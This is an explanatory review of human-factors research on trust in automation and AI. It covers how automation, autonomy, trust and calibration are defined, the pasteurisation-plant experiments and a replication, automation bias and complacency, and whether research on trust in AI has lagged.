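# Trust in automation and trust in AI: how the research has shifted and what is still missing

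## What do researchers mean by automation, autonomy and trust?

Trust in automation is a subject within human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Researchers ask when people hand a task to a machine, when they refuse to, and whether either choice fits what the machine can do. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (2021), a review, dates the start of substantial work to the 1980s. For a long time, the research dealt mostly with autopilots, alarms and process controllers that followed rules written by their designers. Machines that learn from data now do many of the same jobs. One possible criticism is that too few people have studied trust in these newer systems. Another is that many have studied it, but with theory and questionnaires made for the older ones. Judging either criticism depends on what automation, autonomy and trust mean, and researchers do not all use these words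 in the same way.

### Automation, learning-based systems and AI agents

The most familiar definition of automation comes from Parasuraman and Riley (1997), who define it as a machine, usually a computer, performing a "function that was previously carried out by a human". A US Federal Aviation Administration design standard, *Automation* (2003), uses nearly the same wording and credits them. Taken strictly, this definition excludes machines that do something no person ever did, such as checking the vibration of a thousand pumps every second. A later wording, which the textbook chapter *Automation* repeats, covers such cases by adding functions that a human "conceivably could" carry out.

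Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), define automation without mentioning the human, as "technology that actively selects data, transforms information, makes decisions, or controls processes". This is broad enough to include almost any AI system. Neither definition mentions how the machine arrives at its output, so neither excludes a machine that has learned its behaviour. Benk, Kerstan and colleagues later needed to decide which studies to count for *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023), so they distinguished AI from traditional automation by its ability to learn. From here on, automation without further qualification means a machine that works by rules fixed in advance. A learning-based system is one whose behaviour comes from training on data and may change with further training or use.

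A plant that pumps a corrosive liquid could use three devices to watch the same pump.

An engineer sets an alarm to sound when a bearing passes 90 °C. It will still do so in ten years if the sensor keeps working. In *The age of machine autonomy*, Bächle (2023) would call this alarm merely automatic because it reacts to a simple threshold, and would reserve "automated" for systems whose programmers tried to anticipate every eventuality.

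Another is a fault classifier. Engineers trained it on old vibration recordings, each labelled with the fault that technicians later found, and it sorts new recordings into "worn bearing", "blocked inlet" or "healthy". Nobody wrote the rule it uses to sort them. Every month the engineers retrain it on new recordings. This is a model update, a change to a learning-based system after people have begun to use it. After an update, the classifier may label a recording "worn bearing" in April that it labelled "healthy" in March.

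The last device is an AI agent, a learning-based system that plans and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. To keep the pump running, as instructed, the agent reads the classifier's output and the maintenance log, requests another measurement, settles on a diagnosis, orders a new bearing and books the repair crew. If the usual supplier has no bearings in stock, the agent may choose a different part, a case its designers may well not have considered. Autonomy, in the sense that matters most for trust, is this capacity to choose actions in situations the designers did not specify, with little or no supervision. The classifier also learns, but it has hardly any autonomy because it can only label recordings.

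An operator who trusts the alarm relies on its threshold and its sensor. If she trusts the classifier, she also assumes that her pump resembles the pumps in the recordings used to train it. If she trusts the agent, she accepts a series of decisions, some of which she will see only after the invoice arrives.

### Is autonomy a degree or a kind?

Many engineers place autonomy at the upper end of a scale. The best-known scale, which Sheridan and Verplank published in 1978, has ten levels. At the lowest, the computer offers no assistance and people do everything. Further up, it offers options and a person chooses. At the highest, the computer selects the task, executes it, and decides whether to tell anyone. On a single scale like this, the two words "automation" and "autonomy" hardly need separate meanings. *Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis* presents the steps as degrees of automation,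 while *Ethics of Autonomous Collective Decision-Making* presents the same ten as levels of autonomy.

Engineers have good reason to treat autonomy as a matter of degree. Antsaklis and Rahnama (2018), in *Control and Machine Intelligence for System Autonomy*, define autonomy as the ability to "attain a set of goals under a set of uncertainties". Both sets can grow one item at a time. A controller that holds a pump's pressure steady becomes more autonomous when it can also cope with a leaking valve, and more autonomous again when it can cope with a failed sensor, but it remains the same kind of machine. *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior* (2024) adds that, in practice, a system with a higher level of autonomy needs a human less.

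In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) propose a newer version of the scale, based on what the agent is permitted to do. Its five levels are defined by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. They treat the level as a design decision, separate from the agent's capability. At the plant, if the manager requires an engineer to sign each order, the engineer is an approver. If the manager drops that requirement, the engineer becomes an observer, and the agent's autonomy increases without any change to the model.

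Others hold that autonomy is different in kind from automation. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021) make this case most fully in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*. On their account, the designer or operator of an automated system decides beforehand the contexts and conditions in which it operates. An autonomous system can respond to situations nobody designed it for, because it learns and generalises, and it has some authority to direct its own actions. Adaptive automation, which steps in when it detects, say, that an operator's workload is too high, still counts as automation for them, because someone programmed both the threshold and the response.

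The main example Lyons and colleagues give is a pilot who sets a heading on an autopilot as readily as people pick a floor in a lift, but who would likely recoil from flying a dangerous mission with an autonomous drone in place of a trusted human wingman. The pilot's life depends on both machines. Lyons and colleagues consider the difference in reaction "qualitative and real", and think that working with the drone triggers social habits that people evolved for cooperating with one another. This explains the interest in human-autonomy teaming, in which people and autonomous systems hold distinct, interdependent roles.

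The illustration is weak because the wingman's job is more dangerous than the autopilot's and harder to check, so a drone that ran entirely on fixed rules might cause the same recoil. Lyons and colleagues also concede that all machines are deterministic and algorithmic, and that the distinction lies "in the eye of the human beholder". That leaves the claim that people respond to some machines as tools and to others as partners. This may well be true, but engineers cannot use it to determine which machines belong in which group.

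Researchers who see a difference in kind between automation and autonomy also disagree about where the boundary falls. Goodrich and colleagues report a common usage in which automation means fixed action patterns and autonomy means responding to changes in the environment. In their example, a toaster with a timer is automated, while one that senses how brown the bread is has moved towards autonomy. Hancock's 2017 definition, quoted in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, sets a much higher bar, limiting autonomy to systems that learn, evolve and "permanently change their functional capacities". An agent whose model stays frozen after release would not qualify, even if it improvised a repair that no one had foreseen. The chapter *Automated control and autonomy* requires only that a system perform its intended tasks from its current state, knowledge and sensing, without human intervention.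 Read literally, this definition includes the plant's alarm.

Using "autonomy" loosely can make research findings hard to interpret. *Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human Robot Interaction* gives the example of people who hesitate to deal with a robot. If autonomy means that the user has less control, people hesitate because they lose control, but if it means that the robot has a sophisticated mind, they hesitate because its intelligence is threatening. Observing more people hesitate would not show which explanation is right.

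*Ethics of Autonomous Collective Decision-Making* splits autonomy into self-sufficiency (doing a task without outside help) and self-directedness (choosing one's own goals). The repair agent is largely self-sufficient but has little self-directedness, because the plant gave it the goal. The two sides in the dispute over degree and kind describe different things, so they disagree less than they appear to. One is how much the plant hands over, a matter of degree that the manager can change in an afternoon. The other is whether anyone could have listed the machine's responses in advance. That is closer to a yes-or-no question, though not a clean one, since a program with ten thousand interacting rules can surprise its programmers too. Foreseeability matters more for trust, because it affects how well a good record in familiar cases predicts performance in the next case.

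### Trust, trustworthiness, reliance and calibration

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals in a situation involving uncertainty and vulnerability. "Agent" here means a person or a machine, not only an AI agent. Both conditions are necessary, so an operator who can predict exactly what an alarm will do, or who loses nothing if it fails, has no need to trust it.

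Researchers disagree about whether trust is an attitude, an intention or a behaviour. The organisational psychologists Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) define it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, which makes it an intention. *A Review of Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, by Lockey, Gillespie and colleagues, likewise describes an intention to accept vulnerability. A few authors equate trust with the risky act itself. Lee and See borrow a scheme from social psychology in which beliefs feed an attitude, the attitude feeds an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. They define trust as the attitude and reliance as the behaviour of letting the system act or adopting its output. They separate the two because workload, time pressure and confidence in one's own skill also affect behaviour, and a researcher who calls the behaviour "trust" will attribute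 the effects of all these factors to trust.

A person can therefore rely on automation without trusting it. A night-shift technician with forty pumps to watch and an hour to inspect three may think the classifier is poor but still send the crew to the pumps it flags, because the alternative is to choose at random. Benk and colleagues discuss such "reliance without trust" as a recognised case, and Lockey and colleagues cite research in which an AI system's errors made it seem less trustworthy without necessarily making people less compliant. It can even be sensible to rely on a system that does the job worse than the person would, since, as the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) points out, doing so may free the person's attention for something more important. A person can also trust automation without relying on it, as when an operator means to use it but has no time to switch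 it on. Counting how often people accept a machine's advice therefore measures reliance, and is evidence about trust only if the study has accounted for the other causes of reliance.

Trustworthiness refers to the properties of a system, not of the person using it, that would justify trust. Benk and colleagues list reliability, robustness and transparency among the properties that researchers propose. Reliability is the narrowest of these. It is the share of cases in which the system performs correctly, and the figure means little unless it is given for a stated set of tasks and period.

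Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. Lee and See draw it as a graph with the system's capability along the bottom and trust up the side. Trust is calibrated on the diagonal, too high above it (overtrust) and too low below it (distrust). They also define resolution and specificity, which people often forget. Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. Suppose the classifier gets 95% of worn bearings and 60% of blocked inlets right, and the technician rates her trust at 8 out of 10 for bearings and 7 for inlets. She correctly trusts it more on bearings, but the difference is far too small. Specificity is whether trust applies to a particular function or moment, or to the system as a whole. A technician whose trust in the classifier is right on average may still trust it too much or too little on each type of fault.

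### Misuse and disuse

People can rely on automation too much or too little, and the usual names for these failures come from Parasuraman and Riley. Misuse is overreliance, which means relying on a system when it is wrong or unfit for the task. People may stop monitoring the system or give its output too much weight in their decisions. The resulting errors are called automation bias, and they include missing a problem because the machine did not flag it and following the machine when it is wrong. Lee and See cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation failed. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground.

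Disuse is the neglect of automation that would have helped. Parasuraman and Riley trace much of it to false alarms, and these to designers who ignore the base rate, that is, how rare the fault is. The arithmetic is worth doing. Let *p* be the chance that a given check finds a pump with a real fault, *h* the chance that the alarm sounds when there is a fault, and *f* the chance that it sounds when there is none. The chance that a sounding alarm is genuine is then

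*hp* / (*hp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

If an alarm catches 99% of faults, sounds wrongly in 2% of healthy checks, and one check in a thousand involves a fault, then 100,000 checks will include 100 faults and produce 99 true alarms and 1,998 false ones. Fewer than one alarm in twenty is real. An operator who learns to ignore the alarm is right that any single one is probably false, but will also ignore 99 real faults. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more faults, and the designer has to consider the base rate when choosing between them.

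This is why misuse and disuse do not simply mean that the operator was careless. Parasuraman and Riley also use the term abuse for cases where designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the people who must work with it, leaving the operator whatever jobs remain. Abuse can promote both misuse and disuse. Overtrust differs from misuse because it is an attitude rather than an action. The night-shift technician who follows a bad classifier, for example, may be misusing it while thoroughly distrusting it.

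### What trust rests on

If trust should follow trustworthiness, we need to know how people judge trustworthiness. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman proposed that people at work judge one another by ability, integrity and benevolence. Ability is the skill to do what the other person needs, integrity is keeping to principles that person finds acceptable, and benevolence is having motives that agree with that person's interests. All three are perceptions, so a dishonest person can appear to have them.

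Lee and See adapted the list to machines, using terms that Lee and Moray introduced in 1992. The two lists correspond as follows.

| Between people (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman) | For machines (Lee and See) | What it concerns | In the plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Performance | What the system does, and how well | The classifier's record on this type of pump |
| Integrity | Process | How it works, and whether that suits the situation | Whether vibration is a sound basis for the diagnosis |
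| Benevolence | Purpose | Why its designers built it, and whether this is the use they intended | Whether the agent's makers built it for pumps that carry corrosive liquid |

The top row is the secure one because people and machines both have abilities that can be tested. But the sorting is less exact than it looks in a table. In their text, Lee and See count predictability as part of performance, but in their summary of earlier studies they list one author's "predictability" under process.

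Integrity and benevolence change meaning when they are applied to machines. Integrity in a colleague means adherence to principles, while its machine counterpart, process, means how suitable the algorithm is. An operator can trust a machine on that basis only if she can follow how the algorithm works, which is easy with a threshold and hard with a classifier whose rule nobody wrote. Benevolence changes even more, because an alarm has no goodwill of its own. Lee and See therefore look to the designer's intent and to whether the operator has heard about it. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* finds that integrity and benevolence fit machines less well than ability does, and notes that people may not perceive some artificial agents as having these qualities. The designer's intent is also a less certain guide to the behavior of an agent that works out its own steps, and the National Academies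 question the usual assumption that everyone in a team, including machines, shares a goal.

The three grounds support one another. A person who has watched a system perform well will infer that its process is sound, and one who understands the process can estimate how the system will perform in a case she has not seen. Lee and See conclude that trust tends to be stable when it rests on several grounds and can be volatile when it rests on only one. The technician who knows only that the classifier has been right for six months is relying on performance alone, and that six-month record covers six different versions of the model.

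## Why did human-factors research study automation first, and what did it find?

### Control rooms, cockpits and missile batteries

An operator who opens a valve in a refinery may wait minutes or hours to see most of the effect. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) describes such plants, where fluids and heat move through large structures and people follow the process from a central control room. Automatic controllers had been spreading through these plants for decades, and the operator's work had become what engineers call supervisory control. She sets targets for the controllers, watches them, and steps in when something goes wrong. She must repeatedly decide whether to leave a controller running or take over by hand, often before she can see whether her last decision was right.

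During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a relief valve stuck open, but a light on the control panel suggested that it had closed. The light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators misjudged the state of the reactor and cut back the cooling water it needed.

Lee and See open their review with the pilots of an Airbus A320 who trusted the autopilot and did not take over as it crashed the plane. They also cite paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. Both engineers who wanted people to use automation and those who feared people would use it too readily had reason to ask what made an operator trust a machine.

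In air defence, crews face the same decision with far less time. The US military has long used highly automated missile defences, and *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021) notes that people remained responsible for supervising these systems and authorising lethal force. This arrangement failed at least twice during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March, a US Army Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

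Britain's Ministry of Defence concluded that the Tornado's identification equipment had not worked, that the Patriot's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were too broad, and that Patriot crews learned in training to fire early and trust the system. The US Defense Science Board also found that the army had trained operators to trust the software, and that the system operated largely automatically. John Hawley, an army psychologist who studied the shootings, called the crews' trust in the automation unwarranted and uncritical.

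That description is fair, but it can make the trust sound like a personal failing. The crews had very little time and no working identification signal from the Tornado, and they acted as they had been trained to. The shootings came two decades after researchers began studying trust in automation, so they didn't prompt the research, but they show that its central problem was still unsolved in 2003.

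### What automation leaves for the operator

Bainbridge (1983) had described much of this problem in *Ironies of Automation*. Designers who regard people as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operator. The operator must then monitor the automatic system and, if it goes wrong, take over or call someone more experienced. Automation makes these already difficult tasks harder.

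Taking over from an automatic controller requires manual skill. Bainbridge cites studies in which experienced process operators moved a plant smoothly from one level of output to another with as few actions as possible. Operators lose this skill after years of watching a controller do the work, yet they have to take over when the plant is behaving abnormally and needs more skill than usual. They also need knowledge of the process to diagnose the fault, and people gain and keep that knowledge mostly by running the process themselves.

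Monitoring is no easier, because people cannot keep their attention for long on a display where almost nothing happens. A good controller can also hide a developing fault. If a pipe starts to leak, for example, the controller runs the pump faster to keep the pressure on target. The operator sees a normal reading until the pump reaches its maximum speed, and by then the leak is large.

Bainbridge wrote about skill and workload and did not measure trust, but her argument implies a limit to what better trust can achieve. An operator who knows exactly how often a controller fails, and watches it accordingly, may still be unable to do the job any better than the controller because the automation has taken away her practice. A more reliable controller leaves her with less practice and fewer failures from which to learn its weaknesses.

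### Muir's pasteurisation plant

The psychologist Bonnie Muir made the question of trust testable. Her 1987 paper was theoretical and started from research on trust between people. She adopted the sociologist Bernard Barber's idea that trust consists of three expectations. Persistence is the expectation that the natural and moral order will continue. Competence is what a patient expects when trusting a surgeon to operate well, and responsibility is what the patient expects when trusting the surgeon to put the patient's interests first.

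Muir wrote these expectations as a sum and then, because they might affect one another, as a regression equation. Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, set it out in full. With *P* for persistence, *C* for competence and *R* for responsibility, it is

*T* = *B*₀ + *B*₁*P* + *B*₂*C* + *B*₃*R* + *B*₄*PC* + *B*₅*PR* + *B*₆*CR* + *B*₇*PCR*.

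The *B*s are weights, and the product terms let one expectation change how much another matters. For example, if *B*₆ is positive, evidence of responsibility raises trust more in a competent machine than in an incompetent one. The equation was a hypothesis, and Muir had no data to set the weights.

Muir also borrowed an account of how trust grows from research on couples. People first judge whether a partner's acts are predictable, then whether the partner is dependable, and eventually have faith in how the partner will behave in new situations. She expected trust in a machine to develop in the same order.

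Muir and Moray's *Trust in automation. Part II* (1996) reported the experiments. Participants ran a simulated milk pasteurisation plant, in which raw milk flowed from a vat through a pump to a heater. Milk between 70 and 85 °C went on to the output vat, cooler milk returned to be reheated, and hotter milk burned and was wasted. Participants set the heating by hand but could either set the pump themselves or leave it on automatic. They tried to pasteurise as much milk as possible and rated their trust during the task.

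The experimenters independently varied how accurately the pump responded to its target and how accurately the display reported the pumping rate. Each could be exact, wrong by a constant amount or wrong by a varying amount, which gave nine versions of the plant. An operator could therefore face a faulty pump with an accurate display, or a working pump with a faulty display, similar to the misleading light that operators had faced at Three Mile Island.

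Muir and Moray found that trust depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Any sign of incompetence reduced trust, even an error that didn't affect the plant's performance. Distrust in one function of a component also spread to its other functions. An operator who notices that a pump's gauge gives wrong readings may therefore come to doubt the pump itself, even if it works perfectly well. In Lee and See's later terms, her trust lacks specificity.

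Faith was the best predictor of trust at first, followed by dependability and then predictability, the reverse of the order Muir had proposed. People had to decide whether to use the automatic pump before they had seen enough of it to judge its consistency. Later accounts sometimes report Muir's hypothesis as the study's result, as Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues do.

### A failed replication

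Jieun Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, rebuilt the plant and repeated the experiment with twelve male students at the University of Tsukuba, a larger group than the original. They trained for at least eight sessions, then ran each of the nine versions of the plant four times. In her experiment the constant error was 10%, and the variable error was random. Three students let the main vat run empty and crashed the plant, so she analysed the results of the other nine.

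Part of the original account held up. On a 100-point scale, students' trust in the pump averaged 83 when the display was accurate and 75 when the display's error varied. Those who trusted the pump more tended to leave it on automatic more and adjust it by hand less. These correlations were moderate (0.31 and −0.48) and came from 324 ratings by only nine people. But errors in the pump itself had no clear overall effect on trust.

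The order of development did not replicate. Dependability predicted trust best at every stage, from the first use of the automatic pump to the experimental runs. After that first use, it accounted for 90% of the variation in trust, compared with 45% for faith and 42% for predictability. Jieun Lee found similar results in a driving simulator and again in the plant with engineering students, although faith was more prominent among those who said they understood all the subsystems.

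She attributes the difference to people growing used to automation since the 1980s. Her students did leave the pump on automatic about 71% of the time, far more than the original participants did. But the two studies also differed in language, country and software, and nine people are too few to establish an order among three closely related ratings. The original result had the same weakness, so neither order is a safe basis for design.

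She also found that responsibility predicted trust better than competence did in eight of the nine versions of the plant, whereas Muir and Moray had found the opposite. The questionnaire measured competence by asking how properly the pump performed its function, and responsibility by asking how far it performed the task it was designed to do. In a pump these are nearly the same thing, and students gave similar answers to both questions. The reversal is therefore weak evidence about whether people attribute a sense of duty to machines.

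### Trust has a memory

Muir's plant became a standard setup for studying trust in automation. John D. Lee (of Lee and See) worked with Neville Moray on a version that pasteurised orange juice. Their articles appeared in 1992 and 1994, before Muir and Moray published their own earlier experiments. In the study that Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues describe, participants completed 60 trials over three days, during which the experimenters introduced faults, and rated their trust from 1 to 10 after each trial.

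At first, Lee and Moray tried to predict trust from the plant's current performance and whether it currently had a fault. That treats an operator who saw a fault a minute ago like one who has never seen a fault. They therefore added the past:

*T*(*t*) = *φ*₁*T*(*t* − 1) + *A*₁*P*(*t*) + *A*₁*φ*₂*P*(*t* − 1) + *A*₂*F*(*t*) + *A*₂*φ*₃*F*(*t* − 1) + *a*(*t*).

Here *T*(*t*) is trust on trial *t*. *P* is now the plant's performance, measured as output divided by input, and *F* records a fault. *A*₁ and *A*₂ are the weights of performance and faults. The *φ* terms set how much of the previous trial carries over, and *a*(*t*) is random variation.

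To illustrate the first term, suppose *φ*₁ is 0.6 and a single fault lowers trust by 3 points. If performance stays level and the fault has no separate delayed effect, trust will still be 1.8 points down on the next trial, 1.1 on the second and 0.6 on the third. The operator is still suspicious of a machine that has worked properly for three trials. That suspicion is reasonable if faults tend to return, but otherwise it is wasteful.

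John Lee's 1992 doctoral dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, reports that the effects of both brief and lasting faults were spread over several trials. Jieun Lee's summary of the 1992 article adds that trust began to recover even while a fault continued, though not to its earlier level. Later driving studies that she cites found that trust recovered fully after failures, so failures do not always damage trust permanently.

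Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues point out that the equation does not explain why past trust, performance and faults should simply add up, and that anyone who wants to use it elsewhere must first decide what counts as performance and as a fault. In a pasteurisation plant, the experimenter knows both. The equation's weights are also fixed, so a tenth fault has the same immediate effect as a first fault of the same size.

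### Trust compared with self-confidence

Trust alone does not determine whether an operator leaves a controller on. She can also do the job herself, and the choice depends on how well she thinks she would do it. John Lee therefore asked his participants to rate their confidence in their own manual control as well as their trust in the automatic controllers. In a later model by Gao and Lee, which Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues describe, the preference for automation is simply the difference:

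preference = trust − self-confidence.

If one operator rates her trust in a controller at 6 out of 10 and her confidence in herself at 8, the model predicts that she will take over by hand. If another rates them at 4 and 3, it predicts that she will leave the controller on, although she trusts it less than the first operator does. An engineer who looked only at their behaviour would wrongly conclude that the second operator trusted the controller more. Disuse can therefore come from overconfidence as well as from distrust.

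John Lee reports that a time-series model containing trust, self-confidence and individual biases accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in how people used three automatic controllers. A further experiment with different faults gave the model similar support. The biases reflected each person's standing tendency to prefer automatic or manual control, and matched their general attitude towards automation. The percentages are high for a study of human behaviour, but they include variation explained by these biases as well as by trust and self-confidence.

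In his last experiment, he recorded what information operators looked at. They more often checked the automation they distrusted, which is sensible as long as the automation they trust is sound, but if it is faulty, they are checking the wrong automation.

### Missing what the machine misses

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) studied what happens when people stop monitoring an automatic system. In tasks modelled on a pilot's work, participants kept a marker on target and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and corrected problems. The system sometimes missed a problem, which the participants were supposed to notice. Its reliability stayed at either 87.5% or 56.25% throughout for some participants, and switched between these two levels every ten minutes for others.

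People whose system had constant reliability caught about a third of its failures, while those whose system had varying reliability caught about four-fifths. When monitoring the gauges was their only task, people caught nearly all the failures. The researchers called this lapse in monitoring complacency and concluded that it appeared when people had other work to do and the automation behaved consistently.

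Moray later objected to the word "complacency." Someone who checks a dependable gauge only as often as its record warrants will still miss an occasional failure, so a miss does not by itself prove that she was complacent. To prove that, an experimenter must work out how often she should have checked the gauge and show that she checked it less often. The groups still differed in how many failures they detected, but the claim that the first group trusted too much needs this further evidence.

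Professional pilots can make similar errors. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) had 25 airline pilots fly a simulator whose automation occasionally went wrong. Sometimes it silently failed to carry out an instruction, such as a change of heading. Pilots made errors of omission by missing roughly half of these failures. In another case, a false message warned of an engine fire while the other engine indicators remained normal. The pilots shut down the engine, which was an error of commission. Many later remembered seeing signs of fire that had not been there.

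The pilots' memories make the finding especially worrying, because a pilot who recalls confirming evidence will believe that she checked. But the study did not include pilots flying without the automation, so it cannot show how many of the errors the automation caused. Pilots who were told they would have to account for their decisions did no better than the rest. Those who said they felt accountable made fewer errors, though they may have been more careful people to begin with.

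### Three sources of trust

By the 2000s researchers had many such results but no agreed way to organize them. Hoff and Bashir (2015) reviewed 127 experiments reported between 2002 and 2013 and sorted the causes of trust into three layers.

Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation, which may vary with age, culture, gender and personality. Situational trust depends on circumstances such as workload, risk, mood and self-confidence. Learned trust comes from what a person knows about the system. People have some of this knowledge before they use the system, such as the brand's reputation and experience with similar machines, and they gain the rest by watching it perform.

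The layers help in interpreting the earlier experiments. The individual biases in John Lee's work look like dispositional trust, while his time-series equation describes how learned trust changes. In the experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, the extra tasks belong to the situational layer. In most of the plant studies, researchers gave everyone an unfamiliar machine and watched them learn about it, so their methods were best suited to studying learned trust.

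Hoff and Bashir's scheme sorts the causes of trust but does not predict how much trust will change. Its categories are also hard to keep separate. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues describe dispositional trust as resting partly on existing knowledge, which Jieun Lee's account of the model puts under learned trust. A supposedly general disposition may also depend on the machine. Konaev and colleagues cite a survey of 18,000 adults in which 70% of respondents in China said they trusted AI, compared with 25% in the United States, but they also cite a study of attitudes to robots in which Americans were the most positive. A questionnaire about trusting "automation" or "AI" in general may therefore reveal little about how someone will treat a particular device.

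### Why learning systems came later

The simplest explanation for why researchers studied automation first is that it was what people were using. Ingram (2023), in *Calibrating trust between humans and artificial intelligence systems*, argues that a lack of intelligent technology held the field back, and that researchers drew on the military and aviation because advanced automation was most available there. Pak, Rovira and colleagues (2016), in *Does the domain of technology impact user trust*, note that automation reached ordinary consumers only later, in devices such as cameras that recognise a scene and cars that help with parking.

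In 1989, engineers at Carnegie Mellon University had a neural network that had learned to steer a van, but few operators worked alongside learning systems. Most of the AI that reached workplaces in the 1980s was expert systems, programs that applied rules taken from human specialists. A researcher studying trust in AI would usually still have been studying a machine that followed fixed rules.

This explains why researchers chose this kind of machine better than it explains why they started in the 1980s, since automatic controllers are much older. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* points to the arrival of personal computers, which exposed far more people to automation that was flexible and therefore less certain. It also notes that psychologists developed widely used scales of trust between people in the 1970s and 1980s. The second point fits the early work better, because Muir's theory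 borrowed directly from that psychology, while the plant she studied had little in common with a home computer.

Ingram repeats a warning from Pak and colleagues that many early participants were highly trained, and that military culture may have shaped their attitudes to trust and teamwork. The warning applies to pilots and missile crews, but less to the plant experiments that Jieun Lee repeated, where students learned the task in the laboratory. Those studies used machines from expert workplaces, but the students lacked the experts' years of practice, which Bainbridge had said automation erodes.

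Another possible reason is that research funders had more urgent problems, such as accidents in reactors and aircraft, and could not justify spending money to study machines that hardly anyone used. There is little direct evidence for this explanation. Konaev and colleagues found in 2021 that few US military programmes on autonomy or AI directly studied trust between people and machines, and that defence researchers preferred to improve system properties such as transparency and robustness. This suggests that funders can neglect trust even when learning systems are plentiful, but it does not show what funders were thinking in the 1980s.

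Automation was also convenient to study in the laboratory. An experimenter can program a pump to run exactly 10% too fast, or a monitor to catch 87.5% of faults, so every participant uses the same machine and the experimenter knows what caused any change in trust. A real learning system might perform differently for each participant, or improve halfway through the study. This is a good reason to use a simulated machine, but experimenters could have simulated learning too, by programming a pump whose errors shrank with use and telling participants that it was learning. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had already shown that reliability could vary during a session without any loss of experimental control.

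Some researchers studied machines that changed their behaviour while people worked with them. Traditional designers decided once which jobs to give to people and which to machines. *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) lists their usual methods: give each job to whichever does it better, automate everything that can be automated, or choose the cheapest arrangement. Adaptive automation, which engineers developed in the 1980s and 1990s, moves jobs between people and machines during operation. For example, a computer might take over a pump when the operator's errors exceed a set limit or her workload rises, and return it when her errors or workload fall.

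The field also studied adaptive automation, in which an operator's tasks could change during a shift. These systems at most partly resembled learning systems, because they still followed their designers' rules and would make the same switch whenever the same conditions recurred. An operator could learn the rule if the system responded to an alarm, but the switches might well have surprised her if they depended on a measure of her workload that she could not see. Even then, an engineer could have looked up the reason.

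## How has the literature shifted, and what did it keep from automation research?

### Where the claim of a gap comes from

By the late 2010s, people were working with machines whose decisions engineers could not readily explain, and some human-factors researchers feared their field was falling behind. Peter Hancock, in *Imposing Limits On Autonomous Systems* (2017), warned of "ever-more independent, autonomous systems" with which human controllers had less and less contact. He wanted designers to build in constraints that favour people, but doubted that society would respond. He made a similar case on a panel with Brill, Bliss and colleagues on the ethical and legal responsibilities of human-factors professionals. Salmon (2019), in *The horse has bolted!*, a commentary on a later article by Hancock, wrote in his subtitle that human factors "has to catch up with autonomous vehicles".

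Hancock was worried about people losing control of machines. That can happen whether or not psychologists have studied people's trust in them, so his warning is weak evidence of how much research there was. Four years later, Konaev and colleagues, writing for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, said that most research on trust between people and machines dealt with automated systems or older expert systems, and that there was "notably less work on trust in autonomous systems and/or AI".

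This was an expert's judgement. In a note to their report, Konaev and colleagues thank Erin Chiou of Arizona State University for the observation. When they repeat the claim, they cite a 2019 conference paper on trust in human-autonomy teaming that Chiou wrote with four others. Chiou has published experiments on how people cooperate with automated agents, so she was well placed to judge, but the report gives no count of studies on either side. A shorter CSET article repeats the claim without mentioning Chiou, so a reader could easily mistake it for a measured result.

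Konaev and colleagues went through the public fiscal 2020 budget documents of the US Army, Navy, Air Force and DARPA, the Defense Department's agency for advanced research. The word "trust" appeared in 18 of the 789 research components related to autonomy (2.3%) and 11 of the 287 related to AI (3.8%).

In a footnote, they add that other descriptions used related words, such as "assurance", "robustness", "predictability" and "explainability". They do not treat these as synonyms for trust, and they are right, since an engineer can make a system more robust without finding out what its operator thinks of it. But a project on explanations may well include experiments on trust that a one-line description leaves out. They also acknowledge that classified projects may exist. The count also gives small and large projects the same weight. CSET quotes the manager of one DARPA programme as calling its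 simulated dogfights "all about increasing trust in AI".

The more serious problem is that there is no matching figure for automation. If only 2% of projects on autopilots and alarms mentioned trust, the Pentagon would be neglecting trust in machines generally, not just in AI. The figures support only the narrower conclusion that American defence researchers rarely described their work on autonomy or AI as work on trust.

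### What reviewers had already found

Glikson and Woolley had already published a substantial review of trust in AI, *Human Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, in 2020, and Konaev and colleagues cite it. The review covers about 20 years of empirical research in several disciplines and, according to Benk and colleagues, includes 150 articles.

Glikson and Woolley sorted AI into three forms: physical robots, virtual agents with their own identity, and programs embedded in other software, which users may not notice. They also separated cognitive trust, a judgement about the system, from emotional trust, which is closer to a feeling towards it. Cognitive trust depended on how tangible, transparent and reliable the system was, and on whether it was socially responsive. Human likeness mattered specifically for emotional trust. Older automation research had little reason to study emotional trust,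 since few operators in the pasteurisation experiments, for example, probably felt any warmth towards the pump.

They described AI as technology that interacts with its environment and aims to simulate human intelligence. That wording doesn't require the machine to learn, so a robot running a fixed script could count as AI in their review and as automation in another.

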